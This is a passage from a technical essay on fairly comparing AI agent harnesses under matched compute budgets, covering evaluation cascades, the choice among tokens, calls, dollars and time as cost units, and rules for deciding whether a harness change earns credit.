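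### Spending more evaluations on the best candidates

Running every candidate 60 times would remove most of the luck but would cost 20 times as much as running it three times. An evaluation cascade is cheaper because it repeats only the evaluations that matter. Gideoni and colleagues suggest the following procedure for random sampling:

1. Evaluate all candidates on a small validation set.
2. Discard most of them and keep, for example, the top 20%.
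3. Evaluate the remaining candidates again with more repetitions.
4. Choose the winner from the new scores.

A cascade that evaluates 50 candidates three times per question, then ten of them ten times per question, takes 50 × 3 + 10 × 10 = 250 passes over the questions. Evaluating all 50 candidates ten times would take 500. This agrees with Gideoni and colleagues' estimate that a cascade needs half as many evaluations.

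The second stage should use only fresh runs. If it includes the old scores, the luck that got a candidate through the first stage counts again. If ten finalists are equally good and their fresh scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the winner's score would be about 2 points too high on average, down from 5. Using the score from one more run of the winner alone would remove the remaining bias from picking the highest score, but rerunning the same questions doesn't correct for overfitting.

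A cascade can also discard a good candidate that scored poorly by chance in the first stage. An agent that is truly 2 points better than the rest can easily miss the top 20% when the noise has a standard deviation of 2.2. This matters more when the goal is to find the best possible agent than when it is to avoid crediting a false improvement.

Gideoni and colleagues make the final choice by probability of dominance, the chance that one run of a candidate scores higher than one run of every rival, rather than by average score. In their example, one agent always scores 20%, and another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second agent has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses 90% of the time.

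This sensibly keeps a few outlier runs from deciding the comparison, but it measures something different from the average. A developer with thousands of tasks to run should prefer the erratic agent, because it will solve more of them. It would be safer to report both numbers and look closely at any agent for which they diverge.

Better measurement, from the cascade and the new criterion, improved the search. Random sampling found an agent that beat all the earlier ones on the 2025 questions, but it did only about as well as the simplest baseline, a vote over ten answers.

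The other three domains gave similar results for search methods, under different kinds of budget:

- With $20 for each of nine mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square, the baseline that works in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Random sampling did so on four.
- With 24 hours for each of ten machine-learning competitions, the baseline that works in rounds beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six. Random sampling beat it on two.
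- With 50 programs for each of ten hard optimisation problems, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

These experiments also show that a better prompt or problem formulation can be mistaken for a better search procedure if only one method receives it. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, and in one of three runs without the hints. On another problem, rewriting the mathematical formulation let all the methods improve a bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, a larger gain than any search had made under the old formulation.

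### Games where harness search won

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on Terminal-Bench. The remaining failures may come from the model's limits, and a shell may already be enough of a harness for most of the tasks. They therefore looked for harder tasks that are less familiar to the models and give richer feedback, and compared sequential refinement with harness scaling on two sets of games.

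In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays simple visual games without knowing the rules or the goal. For each completed level, it scores the smaller of 1.15 and (human actions / agent actions)², so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 0.25. The budget was 2,000 actions per game. In EdgeBench's game tasks, the agent writes a program that plays an existing game such as NetHack, submits it for a score and improves it over 12 hours.

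| Benchmark and model | Fixed harness | Editable memory | Editable memory, skills, tools and hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

On EdgeBench, harness scaling raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

The ARC-AGI-3 gains are large and spread across most of the 25 public games. With Opus 4.8, the fully editable harness beat the fixed one on 19 games and lost on 4. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it won on 18 and lost on 6.

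Most of the harness activity was writing and running small programs. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match symbols that could be rotated or mirrored. With editable memory alone, it misread the symbols, tried combinations one after another and had cleared only one of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote a program that compared the symbols pixel by pixel in all eight orientations and finished the game in 256 actions. In another game, Opus 4.8 solved the last level in 20 actions instead of 133 by writing a program that searched possible moves before making any.

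That program shows a weakness in the budget. Moves in the game count against both the budget and the score, but moves that the agent tries out in its own code count against neither. Opus 4.8 ran its tools about 132 times per game. The two methods had the same limit on actions, but they may have used very different amounts of computation. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that search won under matched budgets is right if the budget is measured in actions, but unproven if it is measured in tokens.

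It is also unclear whether evolving the harness caused the gain. People had designed the memory system, and the fixed harness was that system with the memory switched off. People also added the functions for writing and running tools. A fixed harness that let the agent run its own code from the start might have captured much of the gain. The gain also may not last with better models, because the original version with editable memory reportedly gets a perfect score on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5.

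The EdgeBench comparison is fairer on both counts. Its 12 hours included the time spent editing the harness, during which the agent had to wait. The starting harnesses were Claude Code and Codex, commercial coding agents that can already write and run programs. Harness scaling still did better, so this is the study's best evidence that editing a harness can be a better use of a budget than working on the solution.

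The evidence covers only five games with two runs each. Harness scaling came out ahead in four games with Opus 4.8 and three with GPT-5.4, and about 70% of GPT-5.4's total gain came from one theme-park game. Most of the edits were to the agent's memory. The meta-agent pointed out mistakes, broke repetitive loops and reminded the agent of details, much as a reviewer would. Wang and colleagues didn't test a reviewer that reads the logs at the same intervals and sends comments without changing the harness.

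The result also depended on the time budget. After two hours, GPT-5.4 averaged 41.0 with sequential refinement and 32.8 with harness scaling. The two were about level after four hours, and harness scaling led by 3.9 points after twelve.

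## Tokens, calls, money and time as measures of compute

Any equal budget leaves some resource uncounted, as the limit on game moves did with tokens on ARC-AGI-3. An agent limited in one resource can often gain accuracy by using more of another, and a search that keeps whatever scores highest will tend to find such substitutions.

### Kinds of tokens

Input tokens are everything the model reads in a call, including the instructions, the tool descriptions, the task and the earlier messages. Output tokens are everything it writes. Reasoning tokens are the output that comes before the answer. They are often hidden from the user, but providers normally bill them as output. Cached tokens are input that the provider recently processed and kept. Reusing them costs less than sending fresh input, though some providers charge extra for storing them.

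*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which compares agents at board games, treats cached tokens as part of input and reasoning tokens as part of output. It counts each token once, whereas adding all four numbers would count some tokens twice. Other usage reports list cached tokens separately from input, so those two numbers have to be added.

Agents usually read far more than they write, because the model doesn't remember earlier calls and the history has to go in again each time. If the opening prompt has P tokens and each call adds a tokens to the history, n calls read a total of

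n · P + a · n(n − 1)/2

If the first call has P = 2,000 input tokens and each later call has a = 1,000 more than the one before, 15 calls use 135,000 input tokens in total and 30 calls use 495,000. Doubling the number of calls makes the total input about 3.7 times as large.

### Calls

A count of model calls is easy to collect and doesn't depend on prices. It works well when every call is about the same size, as in a vote over answers to the same prompt.

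A limit on the number of calls still lets a harness use more compute by making each call longer. The harness can ask for five drafts and a final choice in a single reply, allow more reasoning, or fill the prompt with worked examples. Even without such changes, the calls in a long run differ greatly in length. In the example above, the first call reads 2,000 tokens and the thirtieth reads 31,000.

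Steps and turns are even less reliable measures, because their definitions vary between harnesses. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, reports that Kimi K3 in one harness reached top accuracy in roughly half the steps that ReAct-style prompting needed for similar scores. It also warns that steps and tokens are counted differently in every harness, so comparisons between harnesses are only indicative. A run with half the steps could have used half the compute, or just as much if each step was larger.

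### Tokens

Token counts don't change when a provider changes its prices, and for a single model they track computation much more closely than call counts do. They are a good default when the incumbent and the candidate use the same model.

If a search can also choose the model, a token limit favors larger models, which do more computation per token. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* notes that token counts from different models don't represent equal compute. Models also split text into tokens differently, so the same page can take more tokens in one model than in another. A limit on completion tokens, like Yang and Shi's, doesn't restrict how much the agent reads.

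A plain sum of input and output has the opposite fault, since it counts a token read the same as a token written, although providers charge several times as much for the second. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Escher-Loop*, convert everything into output-equivalent tokens:

T_eq = T_out + 0.25 · T_in

Here T_out and T_in are the output and input tokens. The factor of 0.25 reflects the API's prices, since an input token cost a quarter as much as an output token. Escher-Loop evolves both programs for mathematical problems and the prompts that improve those programs. It and its baseline, a search with a fixed hand-written method, each had 10 million equivalent tokens per problem.

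The ratio of input price to output price differs between models. At the prices Kapoor and colleagues recorded in September 2025, input cost a quarter as much as output for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fifth for Claude Opus 4.1 and an eighth for GPT-5. Suppose one run reads 20 million tokens and writes 5 million, while another reads 4 million and writes 9 million. Both come to 10 million under Liu and colleagues' formula. With GPT-5's ratio they come to 7.5 and 9.5 million, so the second run would get 27% more in a comparison that looked equal.

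Liu and colleagues write that their normalization rules out unequal inference compute as an explanation for the results. This overstates what a measure based on prices can show. A model does roughly as much arithmetic to read a token as to write one. Output tokens cost more mainly because the model writes them one at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently.

The formula also leaves out work done by ordinary programs. One problem was to place as many points as possible in 11 dimensions without any two being too close. Escher-Loop's best program for it runs its own search for up to 280 seconds without using any tokens. The baseline's programs could presumably do the same, so this isn't evidence of an unfair comparison. But if one method had learned to use much more processor time, a token budget wouldn't show it.

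### Money

Money is the only one of the four units that adds up different models and different kinds of tokens in a single number. *ParetoSaddler* (2026), a method for improving harnesses in both quality and cost, calculates the cost of a run as

c = Σ (ρ_in · T_in + ρ_cache · T_cache + ρ_out · T_out), summed over all calls

where each ρ is a price per token and T_in now means fresh input only. Dividing by ρ_out would give an output-equivalent count with a separate weight for cached tokens, which Liu and colleagues' formula lacks. There is no term for storing tokens in the cache, so the formula understates the bill when a provider charges extra for that.

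In *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (Wang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), the agents stay the same and share a growing collection of notes. The paper reports cost in dollars, including both cache writes and cache reads at each model's published rates. This cost covers every model call, including failed attempts and the discussions that produce the notes. Wang, Yoon and colleagues chose dollars over raw tokens so that methods that use the cache to different degrees remain comparable.

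On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, their system solved 64% for $208. They also reran two systems that improve the agent itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine solved 54% for $713, and HyperAgents solved 42% for $431. Part of the saving may come from caching, because the discussion prompts put their unchanging text first and mark it for the cache. Caching lowers the bill without reducing the number of tokens, and the main results report only dollars. A task left the pool once an agent had solved it, so 64% is the share solved at least once in up to ten rounds. The main comparisons don't include plain retries at the same cost.

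When a test limits spending, its result depends on prices and discounts. A search can stay within the limit by switching to a model that is temporarily cheap, rearranging prompts to suit one provider's cache, or using a discount for slow bulk processing. Prices can also change between two tests. Kapoor and colleagues report that the price of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell by 80% after its release. If developers had tested a candidate using o3 before the cut and the baseline after it, both with $1 per task, the baseline would have had five times as many tokens. Developers need to price both agents from the same list.

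Even careful accounts of cost can be far off. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan (2026) compared the costs reported on a large agent leaderboard with standardized estimates based on token counts and found that they differed by a factor of up to 11.7.

### Time

Users notice elapsed time while they wait, and it includes slow tools and test suites that token counts don't cover. Limiting only elapsed time encourages running attempts in parallel. The agent in the earlier retry example, which succeeds on 30% of its attempts, could make all five at once and finish in about the time of one. But it would always make five attempts instead of 2.8 on average, so the faster version costs about 80% more for the same accuracy.

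Kapoor and colleagues added up the duration of every call on HumanEval, which removes the advantage of running calls in parallel. But users can't work out from this total how long they will wait, so it is sensible to record elapsed time as well.

Time is also the hardest unit to reproduce. Kapoor and colleagues ran their later evaluations on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which took hours instead of the weeks needed to run the tasks one by one. They don't consider the timings reliable, because start-up times, network delays, server load and providers' rate limits all affected the results. A small timing gain measured under such conditions shouldn't earn a candidate any credit.

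### When tokens and money disagree

Several of these points rely on data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues first described in October 2025. HAL runs agents on many benchmarks through one program, which logs every model call with its tokens and cost. The team spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts (single runs of an agent on a task), using nine models and nine benchmarks that cover coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service.

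They drew each benchmark's Pareto frontier twice, once using dollars and once using tokens. The most expensive run was on the dollar frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. They ran Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, on eight of the benchmarks and left out the ninth because it would have cost an estimated $20,000. The model was on the token frontier in three benchmarks but on the dollar frontier in only one, CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers.

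The difference arises because Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10. With the same mix of input and output tokens, an agent on Opus 4.1 would cost between 7.5 and 12 times as much per token as one on GPT-5. If credit depended only on token counts, a switch from GPT-5 to Opus 4.1 that raised accuracy without adding tokens would be treated as a free improvement.

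In the board-game comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenAI's Codex harness was on the frontier in ten games when compute was measured in dollars, but in three when it was measured in tokens. In 7 Wonders, GPT-5.6 Sol in another harness was the only agent on the token frontier because it had the highest rating and used the fewest tokens.

HAL's dollar figures are known to be wrong for SWE-Agent, its specialized coding harness, because they price every token at the full rate even though SWE-Agent caches its prompts. This affects one of the leaderboard's general findings, that a generalist harness was less accurate than specialized ones but cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons. Half of those comparisons were on software tasks with SWE-Agent as the specialized harness, and some of their results might change with correct cache prices.

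A label such as "high reasoning effort" can't serve as a unit either. HAL's software set it to 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what its own setting means. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy.

Most HAL results come from a single run because repeats were too expensive, so the exact frontier counts are uncertain. Srinivasan analyzed 58,197 HAL records from seven benchmarks and found that 27 of the 35 steps along the cost frontiers were statistically unresolved. The price gap between Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 isn't affected by this noise, so the disagreement between the units is better established than any one agent's place on a frontier.

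Newer editions don't clearly change these findings. The 2026 conference version gives the same number of rollouts, models and benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the total cost at about $46,000 for 242 agent runs, after some additions. The leaderboard's website now lists 26,597 rollouts on the same number of benchmarks. The website also includes models outside the original nine, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so individual frontiers may well have moved. But Kapoor and colleagues don't seem to have published updated one-in-nine and three-in-eight counts, and they have paused adding new models.

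### Research and purchasing

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al.) argues that scientific comparisons and purchasing decisions need different units. A researcher wants to know which change to a model caused an improvement. Dollars are a poor unit for this because the result would change whenever prices did, and a large company with lower costs would have an advantage unrelated to its methods. Researchers therefore tend to control for quantities such as training compute or parameter count.

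Buyers need to measure cost itself, and for them a price cut is a real improvement. Substitutes for cost can mislead. Mistral promoted one of its models with a chart that used active parameters, the part of a model that works on each token, as a stand-in for cost. The chart made Mixtral 8x7B look about as expensive as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral as for Llama. Arena, which runs a public leaderboard for agents, takes the buyer's view and uses price per task in real user sessions as its main cost measure.

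How a benchmark presents its tasks can also distort cost. NovelQA has a model read a whole novel and then answer all the questions about it at once. Kapoor and colleagues compared this with retrieval, where the model sees only passages relevant to the question. The two methods were about equally accurate, and retrieval cost half as much on the benchmark. For users who ask one question at a time, retrieval cost less than a twentieth as much, because the whole-novel method had to process the novel again for every question. Prompt caching would narrow that gap if the questions came close together.

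Crediting a harness change is closer to the researcher's problem than to the buyer's, which is deciding whether to deploy it. The choice of unit matters less when the model is kept fixed. Kapoor and colleagues used dollars in their HumanEval comparison, but almost all the cost came from GPT-4, so they expected the cost ratios between agents to hold if prices changed. If a candidate also changes the model, no unit of compute can separate the new harness's effect from the new model's, so the incumbent harness has to be run on the new model as well.

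### A change that saves tokens and costs more

Suppose an incumbent agent makes 30 calls per task. As in the earlier example, it starts from a 2,000-token prompt, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to its history, of which the model writes 400. A candidate agent solves the same number of tasks with the same number of calls, but its control code keeps only about 4,000 tokens of useful history for each call.

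The provider charges $2 per million fresh input tokens, $0.20 per million cached tokens and $8 per million output tokens, with no fee for storage. Its cache works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same. The incumbent adds text only at the end, so nearly all its input is cached. The candidate rearranges its history on every call, so only the opening prompt is cached.

| Per task | Incumbent | Candidate |
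|---|---|---|
| Calls | 30 | 30 |
| Fresh input tokens | 31,000 | 122,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 464,000 | 58,000 |
| Output tokens | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| All tokens | 507,000 | 192,000 |
| Output-equivalent tokens (T_eq) | 135,750 | 57,000 |
| Cost without cache prices | $1.09 | $0.46 |
| Cost with cache prices | $0.25 | $0.35 |

The candidate uses 62% fewer tokens but costs 40% more. The output-equivalent count doesn't reflect the higher cost because it has no separate weight for cached tokens. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the provider. Without a cache discount, the candidate would cost less than half as much as the incumbent.

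The unit also determines how strong the matched-budget baseline is. The incumbent can make 17 calls if its budget matches the candidate's in tokens, but 38 if it matches in money. A candidate that beats the 17-call version could easily lose to the 38-call version, so the developers should choose the unit before they see the results.

### What to record

Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing input and output token counts next to dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the costs at current prices, and they built a simple web page that does this. With caching and parallel agents now common, a useful record needs more detail. For each task and each model call, it should contain:

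- the exact model version, the provider, the date and the reasoning setting, since HAL found that one provider had replaced a model under an unchanged name
- fresh input, cache reads, cache writes, output and reasoning tokens, with a note on which of these include others
- the start and end time of the call, and of any tool the agent ran
- whether the call belonged to a failed or abandoned attempt, because those cost money too

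The record for the whole experiment should add the price list with its date and any discounts, the number of runs in parallel, the processor time used by programs the agent wrote, and fees for outside tools such as web search. Others can then calculate calls, tokens, output-equivalent tokens at any price ratio, dollars at any price list, and both elapsed and summed time. To estimate the cost with a different provider's cache, they also need the prompts, or at least the length of the unchanged beginning of each prompt and the time since the previous call.

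## Rules for deciding whether a change earns credit

Once developers have measured accuracy and cost, they need a rule for deciding whether a change earns credit. In an invented case with 100 tasks, the incumbent solves 60% of them at $1 per task, or 70% at $3 per task if it votes over several answers. A candidate with a new review step solves 72%, also at $3 per task. The rules in current use differ on whether this candidate is an improvement.

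### A fixed budget cap

The simplest rule is to set a limit B and choose the most accurate agent whose cost C stays within it:

maximise A(h) subject to C(h) ≤ B

*AgentBalance* (Cai, Ning and Liu, 2025) is a method for building multi-agent systems within separate limits on token cost and elapsed time. A cap stops a search from drifting towards ever more expensive agents, and it suits a user with a fixed budget.

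Extra spending below the cap carries no penalty. With a $3 cap, the candidate gets credit for its full 12-point lead over the incumbent, even though the incumbent left $2 unused. The comparison is fair only if the incumbent may also spend up to the cap.

Cai and colleagues limit the average cost, so an agent can spend a lot on one hard task if it saves on others. A limit on each task prevents this but cuts off some runs before they finish. In Yang and Shi's customer-service tests, most of the team's loss came from conversations that ran out of tokens.

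### A weighted utility

Another approach is to convert cost and time into points and subtract them from accuracy. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, had a coding agent rewrite its own code for 15 rounds. They ranked the versions by

U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

The score runs from 0 to 1, and cost and time are measured per problem. The version with the highest utility so far does the next round of editing.

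One more dollar lowers U by 0.25/10 = 0.025, and five more points of accuracy raise it by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Each extra dollar therefore requires a gain of five points to break even, as does every extra 30 seconds. In the invented case, if all the agents take equally long, the extra $2 requires a gain of ten points. Voting gains exactly ten and ties with the incumbent, while the candidate gains twelve and wins. If each extra dollar required seven points instead of five, the candidate would lose.

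In Robeyns and colleagues' utility function, the cost term reaches zero at $10 per problem, so an agent that costs $40 gets the same cost score as one that costs $10. They do penalize agents for exceeding the time limit, stopping them after 300 seconds and halving their utility.

The formula also gives odd results for cheap agents. If an agent costs two cents per problem, a gain of 0.2 percentage points in accuracy is enough to offset tripling its cost. An agent that instantly submits nothing, at no cost, gets U = 0.5. The starting agent solved 17% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks, which gives U = 0.43 at its average cost and time. It still ranked above an agent that does nothing because the ranking also included three easier benchmarks: editing files, finding definitions in a codebase, and competitive programming.

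The table shows four of the versions. The utilities are estimates from the published averages, with equal weight for each benchmark and no timeouts.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Mean of four benchmarks | Cost per problem | Time per problem | Estimated U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 50% | $1.91 | 130 s | 0.59 |
| 12 | 44% | 59% | $1.58 | 104 s | 0.67 |
| 14 | 53% | 62% | $2.20 | 117 s | 0.66 |
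| 15 | 51% | 63% | $1.70 | 115 s | 0.68 |

Version 12 was less accurate than version 14 but ranks above it because it was cheaper and faster. Between the first and last versions, the SWE-bench score tripled while average cost fell by 11% and average time by 12%, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from using more compute.

Cost and time are averages over all four benchmarks. The agent started out overwriting whole files but soon wrote itself tools for small edits, which may have saved enough on the file-editing tasks to offset longer runs on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench score is also noisy, since it comes from 50 tasks and went from 44% to 27% to 53% in three successive versions.

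A utility used like this ranks versions only against one another, so a simple alternative can beat all of them without anyone noticing. Robeyns and colleagues report that in a second experiment, the agent averaged 76% on AIME maths problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The agent used OpenAI's o3-mini for reasoning, and at high reasoning effort o3-mini alone scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond.

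### Cost per correct answer

Dividing accuracy by cost avoids having to choose weights. *HiVA* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that grows a team of agents from a single one, and reports this ratio on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The method averaged 5.5, compared with 5.2 for its rival MaAS and 1.3 for AutoGPT, an early agent. A ratio of 5.5 can mean 5.5% accuracy for $1 or 55% for $10, so it is a poor measure of how useful an agent is.

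*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) inverts the ratio to give the expected cost of one correct solution, which is C/p for an agent with average cost C and success rate p. In the invented case, this is $1.67 for the incumbent, $4.29 for the incumbent with voting and $4.17 for the candidate, so the candidate clearly loses to the incumbent.

This rule treats retries in an interesting way. Suppose that each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and that a perfect verifier stops the agent at its first success. With a limit of k attempts, the cost per correct answer is

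[c · (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p] / [1 − (1 − p)^k] = c/p

The limit on attempts cancels out, so retrying doesn't change the cost per correct answer on a single task. On a benchmark with mixed difficulty, retrying raises that cost. If half of the tasks have p = 0.6, the other half have p = 0 and each attempt costs $1, a correct answer costs $3.33 with one attempt per task and $6.72 with up to five.

Voting does much worse, because every answer adds to the cost. Voting over 40 answers improved PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K but must have raised the cost per correct answer about thirtyfold. Erol and colleagues likewise found that common inference-time techniques typically raise the cost of a correct solution.

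A developer who used this rule would rarely credit accuracy gained from more inference compute, but would often choose cheap agents that fail a lot. *Harness Pro* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of cost-aware harness search, gives an example from Terminal-Bench 2. A harness produced by RHO, an earlier search method, solved 76.3% of the tasks at $1.09 per task. With the model's reasoning effort set to low, it solved 62.7% at $0.45 per task. The cost per success fell from $1.43 to $0.72, so the developer would choose the low-effort version even though it fails on 37% of the tasks.

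The cost of each additional success is a better guide to that choice. Spending an extra $0.64 per task solves another 13.6% of the tasks, which comes to $4.71 per additional success. The extra spending makes sense if a failure costs the user more than $4.71.

The ratio also stops being useful when an agent never succeeds, because the cost of a correct answer is then infinite. Erol and colleagues deal with this by including a human expert among the options, so a task no model can solve costs what the expert would charge.

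### Area under the accuracy-budget curve

All of these rules can judge an agent from a single operating point. Cai and colleagues also compare whole curves. They run each system in several configurations, join the best results with straight lines, as in the convex hulls drawn for HumanEval, and compute the area

AUC = ∫ P(b) db, from b = 0 to B_max

where P(b) is the accuracy at budget b. They start every curve at zero accuracy for zero cost and use the same B_max for every system.

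A developer can't compare areas under the curves when the candidate has only one measured point. In the invented case, the candidate's curve would run straight from zero to 72% at $3, giving an area of 108 (percentage points times dollars). The incumbent's curve also passes through 60% at $1, which brings its area to 160. The candidate would lose by a wide margin only because nobody had run it at $1.

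The area can also give a different winner from the individual budgets. On HumanEval, Cai and colleagues compared AgentBalance with G-Designer, a rival that chooses which agents in a team talk to each other:

| Token budget | AgentBalance | G-Designer |
|---|---|---|
| $0.03 | 87.94% | 86.90% |
| $0.04 | 89.13% | 87.64% |
| $0.12 | 92.20% | 90.73% |
| $0.60 | 95.46% | 95.52% |
| Area under the curve | 1.880 | 1.885 |

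AgentBalance leads at three of the four budgets but has the smaller area. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so an area of 1.88 requires a budget axis that extends to at least $1.88. More than two thirds of the axis therefore lies beyond the largest budget in the table, and AgentBalance's lead at low budgets barely affects the area. A logarithmic axis would give low budgets much more weight and could easily reverse the ranking. The difference of 0.005 in area amounts to only about a quarter of a percentage point of average accuracy.

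The choice of individual budgets can also favour one system. AgentBalance has the same four scores under the token budgets as under the time budgets, which suggests that Cai and colleagues set the budgets to match AgentBalance's four configurations. If so, most of the rival scores are interpolated between configurations above and below the budget. Interpolation can understate what a system would achieve if its developers tuned it for that budget.

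### A Pareto archive

Instead of reducing accuracy and cost to one number, a search can keep every agent on the Pareto frontier. Pan and colleagues do this with a limit of three harnesses, which they call lite, medium and heavy. Each round has four steps:

1. The software runs the current harnesses three times each on ten training tasks, and an analysis agent reads the logs for failures and wasted effort.
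2. For each harness, a planner proposes one change to save money, one to raise accuracy and one to balance the two. Another agent writes the three new versions.
3. All the harnesses, old and new, attempt each validation task once. A language model has written the tests, since the method works without the official ones.
4. The software discards any harness that scores below the original one or is dominated, which means that another harness is at least as good on both accuracy and cost and better on one of them.

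To choose three harnesses from the rest, the software calculates

J = α · d_perf² + β · d_cost²

where d_perf is the distance from the highest pass rate and d_cost the distance from the lowest cost, both as a share of the range among the remaining harnesses. It picks the lowest J for each of three pairs of weights. Squaring the distances lets a good compromise win. With equal weights of 1, a harness with both distances at 0.6 gets J = 0.72, while the cheapest and the most accurate harness each get 1. In a plain weighted sum the compromise would get 1.2 and lose.

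The final tests used 59 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and 100 from SWE-bench Pro, none of which were part of the search. The results below are for GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's Codex harness as the starting point.

| Harness | Solved, Terminal-Bench 2 | Solved, SWE-bench Pro | Cost per task, Terminal-Bench 2 | Cost per task, SWE-bench Pro | Cost per success, Terminal-Bench 2 | Cost per success, SWE-bench Pro |
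|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, unchanged | 69.5% | 59.0% | $0.89 | $1.88 | $1.28 | $3.19 |
| RHO | 76.3% | 80.0% | $1.09 | $2.68 | $1.43 | $3.35 |
| RHO, low reasoning effort | 62.7% | 59.0% | $0.45 | $1.08 | $0.72 | $1.83 |
| HarnessPro lite | 72.9% | 72.3% | $0.43 | $0.80 | $0.59 | $1.11 |
| HarnessPro medium | 76.3% | 79.0% | $0.56 | $1.26 | $0.73 | $1.59 |
| HarnessPro heavy | 80.8% | 80.7% | $0.72 | $1.97 | $0.89 | $2.44 |

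On SWE-bench Pro, the medium harness scored 20 points higher than the unchanged harness and cost a third less. Retrying can't explain the gain, because even a single run of the unchanged harness costs more than the medium one.

RHO's gain of 21 points is harder to credit. Running the old harness again on the 41% of tasks it failed would raise its average cost to about 1.41 × $1.88 = $2.65, almost the same as RHO's $2.68. If all tasks were equally hard, the attempts were independent and the verifier was perfect, the old harness would then solve 1 − 0.41² = 83% of tasks. Pan and colleagues didn't run this baseline, but the true figure would be lower, perhaps by a lot, because real tasks differ in difficulty.

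The savings seem to come mostly from matching effort to the task. The evolved harnesses set the reasoning level and the limit on tool calls based on the task description. In one setting, the control code adds a reminder after 14 calls to avoid redundant checks and another after 26 to finish up, then blocks further calls after 44. It adds the reminders at the end of the history so that the earlier text stays in the provider's cache.

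The comparison is less favourable in other units. If the budget is measured in time, the heavy harness had the larger one on Terminal-Bench 2, at 310 seconds per task compared with 260 for the unchanged harness.

An archive can keep a change whose benefit appears only in later rounds. The medium harness on SWE-bench Pro went from 70% at $1.57 after the first round to 77% at $1.66 after the second and 79% at $1.26 after the third. A rule that rejected every increase in cost might have stopped the search before the third round.

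This leniency is also the archive's main weakness, since any agent that costs more and scores slightly higher can enter. In the invented case, the archive would keep both the incumbent and the candidate. Developers can partly fix this by adding the incumbent with voting to the archive. If the candidate had scored 69%, the voting version would have dominated it.

Noise makes it even easier for a harness to reach the frontier, since passing one extra task by luck could be enough. If Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, as the later version 2.1 does, only 20 were left for validation, so each was worth five percentage points. The results on unseen tasks suggest that this noise did little harm here.

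### The margin over a matched-budget baseline

The remaining rule credits a candidate only if it beats the incumbent at the candidate's own budget by more than a margin m:

A(h′, b′) − A(h, b′) > m

In the invented example, the raw gain is 12 points, and voting accounts for 10 of them. The remaining 2 points are the design gain, and the question is whether a gain of that size on 100 tasks could be luck.

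Paired testing makes the most of a small benchmark. Both agents attempt the same tasks, and the developers look only at the tasks where the results differ. Suppose that both agents solve 61 tasks, the candidate alone solves 11, the baseline alone solves 9 and neither solves 19. With u tasks solved only by the candidate and v only by the baseline, out of n, the standard error of the difference is

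√(u + v − (u − v)²/n) / n

The standard error of the paired difference is about 4.5 points here. Treating the two scores as independent would raise it to 6.4 by ignoring that the same tasks are easy or hard for both agents. Even with pairing, the 95% interval for the design gain runs from about −7 to +11 points.

If a new agent scores 2 points higher than the old one on 100 tasks, and their results differ on 20 of those tasks, the new agent has won 11 and lost 9. If the two agents were equally good, each differing task would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 82% of the time. The strongest evidence for a 2-point gain would be a 2 to 0 split, but a split that uneven would still occur half the time by chance. So no pattern of results on 100 tasks could show that a 2-point gain is real. If the agents still differed on a fifth of the tasks, a 2-point gain would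 need about 2,000 tasks to reach two standard errors.

Repeating each task several times reduces the noise from varying model output, but not the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other tasks. An evaluation cascade can reserve the repeats for promising candidates.

The raw gain, by contrast, would probably pass a significance test. If the candidate solved 18 tasks that the incumbent without voting missed, and missed 6 that the incumbent solved, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The test would be valid, but it would show only that the candidate is better than an incumbent with a third of the candidate's budget.

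The margin rule requires an extra run of the baseline at each new budget, and it can reject many real small gains. Ten changes worth 2 points each would all fail the rule on 100 tasks, though together they might add 20 points. Developers can keep such changes provisionally and later test the whole batch against the old harness with a matched budget.

### Cost on tasks that both agents solve

Pairing is also useful for comparing costs. Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, had an agent improve its own code by studying records of its earlier edits, without seeing any benchmark scores. They compared the evolved agents with the initial agent on two measures of cost. One is the average over all tasks, including failures. The other uses only the set S of tasks that both agents solved:

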